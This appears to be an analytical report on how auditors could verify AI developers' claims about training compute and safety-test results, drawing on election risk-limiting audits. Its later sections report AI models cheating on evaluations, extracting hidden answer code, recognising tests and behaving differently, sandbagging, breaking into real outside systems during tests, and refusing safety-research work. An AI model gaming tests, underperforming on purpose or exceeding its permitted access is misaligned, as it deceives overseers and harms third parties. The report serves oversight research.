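An auditor may not have the same chips as the developer, and a training run that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small language model whose training repeats exactly both on the same machine and across different ones. Anyone can check any step of its main training run on Nvidia chips, ordinary computer processors or Apple hardware. The evidence for larger models is more limited. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results on three generations of Nvidia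 chips, but only for one type of layer, and while running a model rather than training it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because developers often generate the answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two programs round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made generation and training agree bit for bit, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) pursues the same goal when the two stages divide the model among chips differently. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an overview of this work, concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem. It also shows that the slowdown can shrink quickly. One method for getting identical outputs from a running model cut throughput by about 61.5% in its original form and about 34% after another team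 improved it.

If a developer trained this way, an auditor could require an exact match, and even one undeclared document in a sampled segment would normally cause a mismatch. But a mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, because chips occasionally make silent errors, and a large run may contain hundreds of them. The check also covers only the segments that the auditor samples.

### Recording everything that crosses the network

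In all these schemes, the developer's own software produces the fingerprints. That software could fingerprint one computation while the chips also ran another. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using separate devices to take the fingerprints. The system is meant for an agreement between rival countries that don't trust each other's chips.

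Inspectors would enclose a group of servers so that data could enter and leave only through monitored cables. On each cable, a simple device called a network tap would copy all the traffic, compute fingerprints of it, and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The developer would store the traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, and keep a list of what each stretch contained. At any later time, the inspectors could choose fingerprints at random and demand the data they were computed from.

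The check would take place inside the developer's data centre, on at least three isolated computer systems, including one trusted by the developer, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each system would compare the data with the fingerprints and rerun the computation that supposedly produced it. The systems would release a short verdict only if they all agreed. If the developer couldn't produce the data for a chosen fingerprint, it would fail that check, much as election auditors count a missing ballot against the reported winner.

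The taps record everything that crosses the cables, so the inspectors could sample from a list that the developer didn't write. If 3,000 random checks found nothing wrong, the inspectors could say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records were false, however many records there were.

The draft's example is a single chatbot request, which needs only a small group of servers. Training is harder to monitor. The enclosure might have to surround every server in the run. Otherwise, the taps would have to handle the much heavier traffic between chips, and Cankaya expects they could record only random samples of it. Rerunning the work is less difficult. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which Cankaya relies on for this part of the design, found that running a model repeatedly gave identical results without special settings, as long as the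 type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips stayed the same. Some models with heavily compressed parameters were exceptions.

Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Much of the equipment already exists, since network taps are common in stock exchanges and telecoms. Other parts, including a hard-wired filter to remove hidden messages from the traffic, still need to be built and tested against attackers. The system doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, but it does need guards, cameras and inspections to make sure that nobody adds an unmonitored cable, as well as defences against leaks through radio signals or power lines.

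### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it carried out a training step correctly while keeping the data and parameters secret from the auditor. Checking the proof takes milliseconds on a laptop, so the auditor wouldn't need a cluster of chips.

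Creating the proof is the expensive part. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that older methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the extra cost to between 2% and 10%, mainly by proving only a random sample of the work. In their design, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting parameters and a description of the model before training begins. The auditor also commits in advance to a random choice of steps to check, which it can't change later. During the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while taps independently record the traffic between servers. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals its choice, and the developer reruns those steps and proves that they match the record.

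Most of the 2% to 10% is overhead from deterministic training, which they measured only on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest is an estimate. For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they suggest combining many small proofs with a few large ones, for a total of about $326,000.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, for a full language model using the kind of arithmetic that AI chips perform. No one has done this yet, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The current design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of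 their parameters for each token. Many frontier developers use at least one of these.

The secrecy comes from mathematics, but the auditor still has to trust the taps. The auditor owns them in the stronger version and relies on the network card manufacturer and its security in the weaker one. Neither version captures traffic between chips inside the same server, and the security analysis doesn't cover a developer that secretly controls the taps.

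### Would either amount to a full recount?

As proposed, both designs check samples rather than doing a full recount. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their method "detection-grade, not universal". If an auditor samples 1,000 steps, a developer that falsified 1% of its steps would escape detection about once in 23,000 audits. But if the developer falsified one step out of 100,000, the auditor would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

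Zero-knowledge proofs couldn't realistically cover the whole run. A proof of one full training step costs about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Even those proofs would check only a sample of the numbers within each step.

Replaying every segment from its saved copy could come closer to a recount. It would avoid the drift that Jia and colleagues found in full runs, and an auditor could process many segments at the same time. With exact reproducibility and fingerprints from independent taps, this would be a good equivalent of a full hand count for checking that the recorded data and settings produced this model and that the recorded run took a certain number of operations. It would cost about as much as the original training. Governments or courts would also have to agree in advance to treat the result as final, which Cankaya's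 draft doesn't provide for. Under the draft, if the three computer systems disagree, they release no verdict and an investigation begins, under rules still to be negotiated.

A regulator that only needs to know whether one run stayed under a compute limit might not need a recount. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations before the run starts, and every proof includes a running total. A larger model wouldn't match the committed description, and extra steps would appear in the taps' count of exchanges between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking whether a run stayed under its limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, if the system can be built.

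The EU's threshold applies to more than one run. The hypothetical developer used 2.4×10²⁴ operations to generate private training text and discarded most of it. An auditor who replayed the training run perfectly would see the text the developer kept and could ask where it came from, but would learn nothing about the discarded text, which was never used to update the model's parameters. Taps on the servers that generated the text might have recorded it, if those servers were on the inspectors' list and the text left the enclosure. Even then, rerunning the generation would show only that a model had written 12 trillion tokens. Whether that computation counted toward the total would still depend on what the developer did with the text and why.

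## Can safety-test results be checked by re-running a sample?

A safety-test result is much easier to store than a training run. The prompts, the model's answers and the scores may fit in a single file, and an auditor can read them without a cluster of chips.

Suppose the developer sends its new model 1,000 requests for help with dangerous tasks. An answer fails if it gives real help. The developer reports 20 failures, or 2%, and its safety policy allows at most 5%.

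That figure rests on four claims: that the model named in the report gave the answers, that the developer scored them by its stated rules, that another run would give a similar result, and that the model is safe in the respect tested. They fare very differently against the five conditions for a sample-first audit:

| Claim | What the auditor samples | Is the list complete? | Does an item show its true value? | Is there a full count? |
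| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The named model gave the answers | Stored answers | Only if the developer kept every run | Yes, if the auditor can reproduce the answer exactly | Yes |
| The developer scored them as stated | Stored answers | Only if the developer kept every run | Yes, where graders agree | Yes |
| The result repeats | New answers to the same prompts | Yes, for the prompts | It shows one of many possible answers | No, but more runs narrow the estimate |
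| The model is safe in this respect | Possible prompts and uses | No | Only if the model behaves as it would in real use | No |

The remaining condition is that the developer must commit to its records before the auditor randomly chooses which to check. For stored answers, the auditor can ensure this by first collecting a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file.

### Regrading stored answers

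A stored answer works much like a paper ballot in an election audit. The auditor draws it at random, applies the scoring rules and compares the result with the score the developer recorded.

The developer reported 20 failures, and 51 would break the 5% policy. If the model really broke it in this run, the developer must have recorded at least 31 failures as passes, which is 3.1% of the answers. The auditor draws 99 answers from the full 1,000, recorded passes and failures alike, and regrades them. If the developer had misgraded 3% or more, the chance of finding no error would be at most 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9%. So 99 answers without an error confirm, at a risk limit of 5%, that the failures in this run were within the policy. (The policy limit and the risk limit are both 5% here only by coincidence.)

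If an error turns up, the auditor can regrade all 1,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, the sample takes about eight hours and the full count about 83. The full count is feasible, and it replaces a wrong figure with the right one, as a hand count does in an election. As in an election audit, a smaller margin requires a larger sample. If the developer had reported 40 failures, 11 misgraded answers could hide a breach, and the auditor would need to regrade about 270 answers without finding an error.

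The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of five random samples, which would have only a 14% chance of including at least one of the 3% that were misgraded.

### Missing runs

The regrading test assumes the developer kept every run. Suppose the model has a 6% chance of failing on each prompt, which is over the limit. A single run of 1,000 prompts still has about a 10% chance of producing 50 failures or fewer. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 65%. An auditor could regrade every answer in the reported run and find no mistakes.

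Compute accounting wouldn't reveal the other nine runs. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the developer's 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2×10¹⁷ operations for the whole test, which one H100 running at peak speed could perform in under four minutes.

An outsider who holds the test prompts is in a better position because the developer can't prepare for prompts it has never seen. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, writes its own tests, keeps the prompts private and publishes every result. By late November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models. But this approach works only for tests that outsiders write and run, and developers also rely on many tests of their own.

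### When graders disagree

Officials in Minnesota's 2008 recount could interpret all but about one vote in 10,000. Graders of AI answers may agree much less often, because they have to decide questions such as whether a vague answer about a dangerous chemical amounts to real help.

Suppose two careful graders disagree on 4% of the answers. A sample of 99 would contain about four disagreements, so the auditor would nearly always regrade everything. Even a full regrade might not show whether there was a breach, because the two graders' totals could differ by as many as 40 failures and the developer's report is only 31 failures away from a breach.

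METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, met a much larger problem of this kind in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it scored cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. An auditor could regrade all of METR's data correctly and still get any of the three estimates, depending on how cheating was scored, so the scoring rule has to be set before the test.

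Graders also have to notice the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five frontier models the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on hacking tasks sometimes cheated. AISI searched the transcripts with an automated monitor, but it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Asking the models didn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts for every capability result the institute publishes.

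AI graders are faster than human graders, but one could make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind. For example, it might pass any answer that opens with a refusal, even if dangerous help follows. Having people regrade a random sample is a good way to catch such a bias, provided they agree with one another.

### Which model gave the answers?

Developers run many versions of a model at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists copies from different stages of training, internal research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The same parameters can also behave differently depending on the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use. A test result that is accurate for one version may therefore not hold for another.

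Exact replay is the most direct way to check which model produced an answer. Before the test, the developer submits a fingerprint of the model's parameters. It then stores every prompt, the settings, the random seed, any output from outside tools, and the answer. The auditor picks answers at random and runs the same model on the same inputs, using the same type of chip and the same software. If the calculations repeat exactly, the text will match, and a substituted model would almost certainly produce different text.

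Re-running a model's answers takes far less compute than re-running its training. A 1,000-token answer from the developer's model takes about 2×10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 at its peak could do in a fifth of a second. Most chips run well below their peak when they generate text, but 99 answers would still take very little chip time. A long task in which the model uses tools for hours would take more, though much less than a training run.

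To re-run a sample of tests, the auditor needs the model's parameters, which the developer may not want to share. One alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program and model it has loaded, so the auditor can confirm that a model with a certain fingerprint produced the answers without seeing the parameters. The developer needn't see the auditor's prompts either. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, OpenMined's PySyft, on H100 enclaves, but so far only with small models that aren't in commercial use. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker's security.

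A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same thing mathematically. Producing one answer takes far less computation than one training step, so it should also require less computation to prove.

All these tools link an answer to a set of parameters. They don't show whether the developer submitted every answer, so a developer could generate 10,000 answers and submit genuine proofs for only the best 1,000. They also don't show that customers are using the same model. To check this, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which let auditors use a model's behaviour to tell whether the version they tested matches the one in public use. The match holds only until the developer next changes something, so auditors would have to keep checking.

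### Running the test again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one run and dangerous help on the next. Unless the auditor reuses the original random seed, a rerun produces new evidence about the model but doesn't check the original answers.

The auditor can treat this new evidence like the ballots in a polling audit. To test the reported 2% failure rate against the 5% limit, the auditor starts a score at 1, draws prompts at random and gets a fresh answer to each. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If the model's true failure rate on these prompts is 5% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 2%, the score takes about 250 answers on average to reach 20. Regrading needed only 99 answers because a single misgraded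 answer shows that something is wrong with the record, whereas a single new failure is consistent with the reported 2% rate.

Even a full re-run of a safety test can't establish a definitive failure count, because the count varies by chance from run to run. If a model fails exactly 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 runs of 1,000 prompts will produce between about 37 and 63 failures. Averaging more runs gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but no single run is more authoritative than the others.

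Differences in settings can matter much more than chance. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, got about 10% when it tested o3 the following April (Gülen 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The gap may have come from a different test setup or a different version of the model. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana described the figure as a likely upper bound from a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI released.

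Both numbers can be correct. OpenAI reported what o3 could do with a lot of computing power, and Epoch AI measured roughly what a customer would get. An auditor who expected the rerun to match OpenAI's number would have accused the company of overstating its result by a factor of two and a half, even though the two had tested different things.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may want a low score, to show that its model can't design a weapon, for example. It then has less reason to draw out the model's best performance than it would on a mathematics test, and may make only a modest effort. A rerun with the same modest settings would confirm the low score. So the auditor and the developer would have to agree in advance on the model version, the tools, the computing allowed per question, the number of attempts and which safeguards are on. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors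 who want to test the worst case need a version without safeguards, because the safeguards might fail.

Outside reruns have mostly agreed with developers' results where the settings are simple. Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements and found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta reported at 69.8% and Epoch measured at 67%.

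The comparison also gives indirect evidence about selective reporting. A company that ran GPQA many times and published its best result would tend to report a higher score than Epoch measured. Six of the eight company scores were higher, by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so chance could easily explain these gaps, and a small amount of selection would not be detectable. Epoch also tested only one model per company, on one well-known test of ability with clear right answers. Safety tests leave developers more choices about what to run, how to score it and what to publish.

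### No full count for safety

Even a perfect record of the 1,000 requests would cover only those 1,000 requests. People can phrase a dangerous request in any language, spread it over many messages, or hide it inside an ordinary task. Nobody can list all the possibilities or put an upper bound on their number, so the worst-case rule for missing ballots does not help.

Random sampling can still put a limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a model has no failures on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from its real traffic, its failure rate on that traffic is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker's requests, which are chosen to make the model fail.

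Gray Swan found that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on one attempt. If repeated attempts were independent, a person who tried 12 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, some attacks would work much better than others, and a determined attacker would look for those. A report that gives only the single-attempt figure can be accurate and still mislead readers about the danger.

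Better methods also find failures that earlier testers missed. In announcing AISI's first report on AI trends, the UK government said that every system the institute tested still had some way around its safeguards. But AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general method for one generation of models, up from minutes for the previous generation. A developer could fairly report that progress, but it wouldn't justify claiming that no method exists, because one new method would refute the claim.

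### Models that recognise a test

A sample of test answers also misleads if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Stark and Xie raised this objection to testing voting machines, whose software might cheat only in conditions that testers fail to imitate. The worry was mostly hypothetical for voting machines, but language models can often tell a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

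These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked. They don't show how often models consider the possibility unprompted, or whether it changes what they do. Some models do bring it up. *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion of being in a test in 41.1% of the samples that the testing organisation Apollo Research examined, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor. It also describes tests in which a DeepSeek model showed such awareness in 77% to 95% of cases where the safety conflict was obvious, but in 25% to 67% when the task was disguised as ordinary engineering or research. Realistic tests therefore reduce recognition, but much of it remains.

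A model may detect signs that it is being tested without mentioning them in its output. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the answer seems to vary by model. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the recognition. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj cites a finding by AISI and the company Goodfire that, among models with public parameters, newer ones mention tests more often and that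 this makes them look safer than they are.

The effect can also go the other way. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply *more* readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. For example, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026. According to 新智元, Anthropic explained that Claude had assumed that everything it first encountered was part of the simulation.

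*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which whether models recognised a test varied independently of whether they acted on that recognition, so a high recognition score doesn't prove that a result is wrong, though it does make the result hard to rely on. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's behaviour because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

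If a model suspects it is being tested, its answers may show only how it behaves during tests. In that case, repeating the test a thousand times would measure that behavior more precisely without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish test-recognition scores next to their safety results. Readers would then at least know which results to doubt.

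A clean result could even be a bad sign. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, found that models could sandbag when prompted but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Several generations of models have appeared since the report.

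AISI also studied whether testers would notice a model that was secretly underperforming. Its paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game in which one team trained five models. Some secretly underperformed on certain tests, and the others were harmless decoys. A second team of testers tried to identify the underperformers without being told which they were. Jordan and Joseph, who worked on the project, wrote that the testers classified only one of the five models correctly.

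Methods that used only the models' answers largely failed. The testers read transcripts, ran automated searches through them and tried prompts designed to make a model confess, but the underperforming models imitated weaker ones too closely. Classifiers that read internal activity worked better until the opposing team found ways to set off false alarms.

Training was the most effective method. When the testers trained a model on a single worked example from the test, it recovered its full performance every time. But harmless models improved too, so a higher score didn't show which models had been hiding something. That may not matter much when auditing a safety claim, because an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs its best score, whatever the reason for the lower one. AISI warns that such training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect example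 is hard to write, and that outside testers often lack the access it requires.

The experiment used models that people had trained to underperform. A model that arrived at the strategy by itself might have to reason about it, which could make it easier to catch. Five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the methods that failed were the ones available to an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers. Rerunning a sample this way would reproduce the low score and seem to confirm the developer's report, which could be wrong even if the developer made it in good faith.

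Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. Apollo expects that without this access, governments and independent testers may soon find it hard to verify strong claims about whether people can keep a model under control.

### What outside reviewers do now

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reproduce a sample of a company's internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as described. They place this at the second of four audit levels and estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that such an audit would take months and cost $1 million or more.

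They expect it to catch carelessness, gaps between a company's policies and its practice, and cherry-picked results. They do not expect it to catch problems in systems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud. The auditors would assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

A risk-limiting audit of sound records needs neither assumption, because it selects at random and its risk limit covers fraud as well as mistakes. Brundage and colleagues' proposal has no risk limit and no rule for how many tests to reproduce. An auditor could add both when checking the stored answers within a test. Sampling whole tests is less promising, because there are few of them and each covers a different danger. A developer that ran 40 tests might falsify only one, and that one might be the only one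 that mattered. An auditor who reproduced ten tests at random would have a 25% chance of picking it.

Companies have begun to give outsiders more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. In these reviews, METR looks for risks that a company may have missed or understated, which is a broader task than checking its reported results.

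Governments do some of this work too. In July 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. In Britain, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two models often refused to engage with some of the work, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged it. One of those two was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so its result applies to the released model only if the snapshot and the released model behave alike.

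Reviews like these also go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that assurance from testing a model becomes outdated faster than assurance about a company's systems or management, because attackers find new methods and developers change the model. They cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, about as long as a thorough audit might take.

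Outside reviewers also work on terms that the companies set. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

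## What can an auditor do when the sample does not confirm the claim?

If a sample of ballots doesn't confirm the reported winner, election officials count every ballot, which either confirms the result or corrects it. An auditor who has no trusted way to do a full recount of an AI developer's report may have to stop at "not confirmed". A false report then stays uncorrected, and an honest developer can't show that its report was accurate.

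On its own, "not confirmed" is weak evidence that a report is false. Suppose auditors check 1,000 reports, of which 40 are false. Their sampling rule confirms at most 5% of the false reports, but by chance it also fails to confirm 10% of the true ones. That is about the same share as when Alice's auditors had to stop at 1,250 ballots. On average, at least 38 false reports and 96 true ones would go unconfirmed. Punishing every company with an unconfirmed report would mostly punish honest companies, but doing nothing would leave almost every false report in place.

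The auditor should therefore find out why the sample fell short. If the cause was bad luck, drawing more items will usually solve the problem, and it doesn't raise the chance of confirming a false claim. More sampling helps much less if the developer has lost records, if the records don't show what a job was for, or if the developer refuses access.

### Checking every record

The auditor could check every record the developer has kept. This is feasible for a log of 500 computing jobs or a file of 1,000 test answers, and it eliminates sampling error. The auditor can also correct mistakes, for example by using the right number in the total when the developer logged a job at half its true size.

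But even a full check of the log can't find a job that the developer left out, and auditors can misread the entries. The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States, warns in its guidance on sampling that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement in the documents. For example, a job logged as a "failed experiment" might have succeeded, and its output might have gone into the training data.

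A full check of an incomplete log may mislead people more than a sample would, because "we checked all 500 entries" sounds final.

The check does establish a minimum for the developer's compute. If all 500 jobs took place and were for training, the developer used at least the 8×10²⁴ operations it reported. A minimum above 10²⁵ would disprove a claim to be under the threshold, but the auditor needs a maximum to confirm one.

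### Assuming the worst about unexplained computing

Election auditors who can't find a ballot count it against the reported winner. Similarly, a compute auditor can treat all chip time that the developer can't explain as training.

Suppose a developer claims to have used less than 10²⁵ operations for training. It reports 8×10²⁴ for training and 6×10²⁴ for other work, such as answering customers' questions. If its chips could have performed at most 1.5×10²⁵ operations in that period, the other work leaves at most 9×10²⁴ for training, so the claim holds even if the developer left jobs out of its training log. If the chips could have performed 1.8×10²⁵, up to 1.2×10²⁵ might have been training, and the calculation can't confirm the claim. The developer may still be telling the truth, since the real figure could be anywhere from 8×10²⁴ to 1.2×10²⁵.

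The maximum is the chips' capacity minus the other work, so it doesn't depend on the reported training figure. A developer that wants to hide training from this test therefore has to overstate its other work. This helps the auditor a lot, because sampling a company's own records can expose false entries but can't find missing ones.

In the example with a capacity of 1.5×10²⁵, training could have passed 10²⁵ only if the developer had invented or mislabelled more than a sixth of its other work, or 1×10²⁴ operations. The auditor draws jobs from the list of other work, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size. If at least a sixth of that work were false, the chance of drawing 17 jobs and finding them all genuine would be at most (5/6)¹⁷, or 4.5%. So 17 genuine jobs would confirm the claim at a risk limit of 5%, without anyone replaying the training run.

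This depends on a sound limit for capacity, which is hard to set. Suppose the developer had 2,000 H100 chips and meters confirm they ran for 25 weeks. At the peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, they could have performed 3.0×10²⁵ operations. The figure of 1.5×10²⁵ is based on an average of at most 50% of that peak, and 1.8×10²⁵ on at most 60%. The auditor can accept the claim only if they can rule out an average above about 53%.

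A ceiling of 50% is probably too low to be safe. Baker and colleagues write that training runs commonly reach around 50%, and that some kinds of work reach about 90%. An H100 can also perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers behind the 989 trillion figure, and the European Commission counts operations in every format equally. The maximum therefore roughly doubles unless the auditor can establish that the developer used 16-bit numbers. The maximum must also include any chips that the developer rented or kept off its books.

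A very cautious ceiling on utilisation protects the regulator but leaves honest developers unable to explain the gap between that ceiling and the computing they actually did. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the best utilisation achievable in practice and help the developer reach it, perhaps with compensation. The developer could also explain some of the gap by listing work that uses chip time but doesn't count towards the EU total, such as repeating intermediate calculations to save memory.

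The test also assumes that none of the other work should have counted towards the training total. Suppose the 6×10²⁴ operations included 2.4×10²⁴ spent on generating private training text. The true total would then be at least 1.04×10²⁵, above the auditor's supposed maximum of 9×10²⁴. Random draws would probably select some of those jobs, but the auditor could struggle to recognise them, because a chip generating training text does much the same thing as a chip answering customers. Customer payments would help distinguish the two, since evidence of them comes from outside the developer's own records.

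This test would be of little use to large companies for their smaller models. A company with 80,000 H100s can perform about 1.2×10²⁷ operations a year at 50% utilisation. To show that a model reported at 8×10²⁴ operations stayed below 10²⁵, it would have to account for all but about 0.16% of that capacity. The test suits a company whose chips together could only just have passed the threshold.

An auditor can also count every disputed test answer as a failure. In the safety test with 1,000 requests, the developer reported 20 failures and its policy allowed 50. If graders disagreed about 25 answers that the developer had marked as passes, the total would rise to 45 and the claim would still stand. If they disagreed about 40, the total would be 60, which is over the limit. This method works because the file has a fixed number of answers.

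### Going deeper

Sometimes the auditor needs better evidence about the jobs already sampled. If the log shows that chips generated 12 trillion tokens of text but not why, sampling more log entries won't help. Project plans, staff messages and interviews might show whether the developer meant to train on the text.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors escalate in stages when findings are ambiguous. They would first ask for an explanation, because many oddities have innocent causes. If doubts remained, they would focus on the site, team or activity in question, for example by sampling more of its records. The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's physical inventory, which is slow and costly. Inspectors of AI companies could then read code that only automated checks had examined. In an extreme case, they could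 demand that the developer turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

A concentrated search is a good way to find a violation, but it can't replace the random sample. If an auditor picks 50 jobs because they look suspicious and finds no violations, those checks don't count as 50 random draws towards the risk limit.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how deeply the auditors look and how much they take on trust:

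| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a small amount of internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed training runs; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of how the company allocated its compute; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
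| 3: High | Several years | All models and training data; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties; tampered chip supplies |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and tests that take sample chips apart | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

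In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at level 1, but that level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

The missing levels matter most for a disputed compute total, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. Their example of a level 3 finding is that the compute accounts rule out any undisclosed run above an agreed size, which is close to what an auditor of the 10²⁵ claim needs. A level 2 audit could still help establish what the declared jobs were for, because it includes interviews and the company's own records of how it divided up its chips.

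None of the levels has a risk limit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high.

### How financial auditors report doubt

Financial auditors often lack evidence they would like to have, and they work under rules about how to say so. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, gives an auditor three alternatives to a clean opinion:

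- A **qualified opinion** means that the accounts are sound except for a particular matter, which may be an error or a gap in the evidence.
- An **adverse opinion** means that the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts as a whole are wrong.
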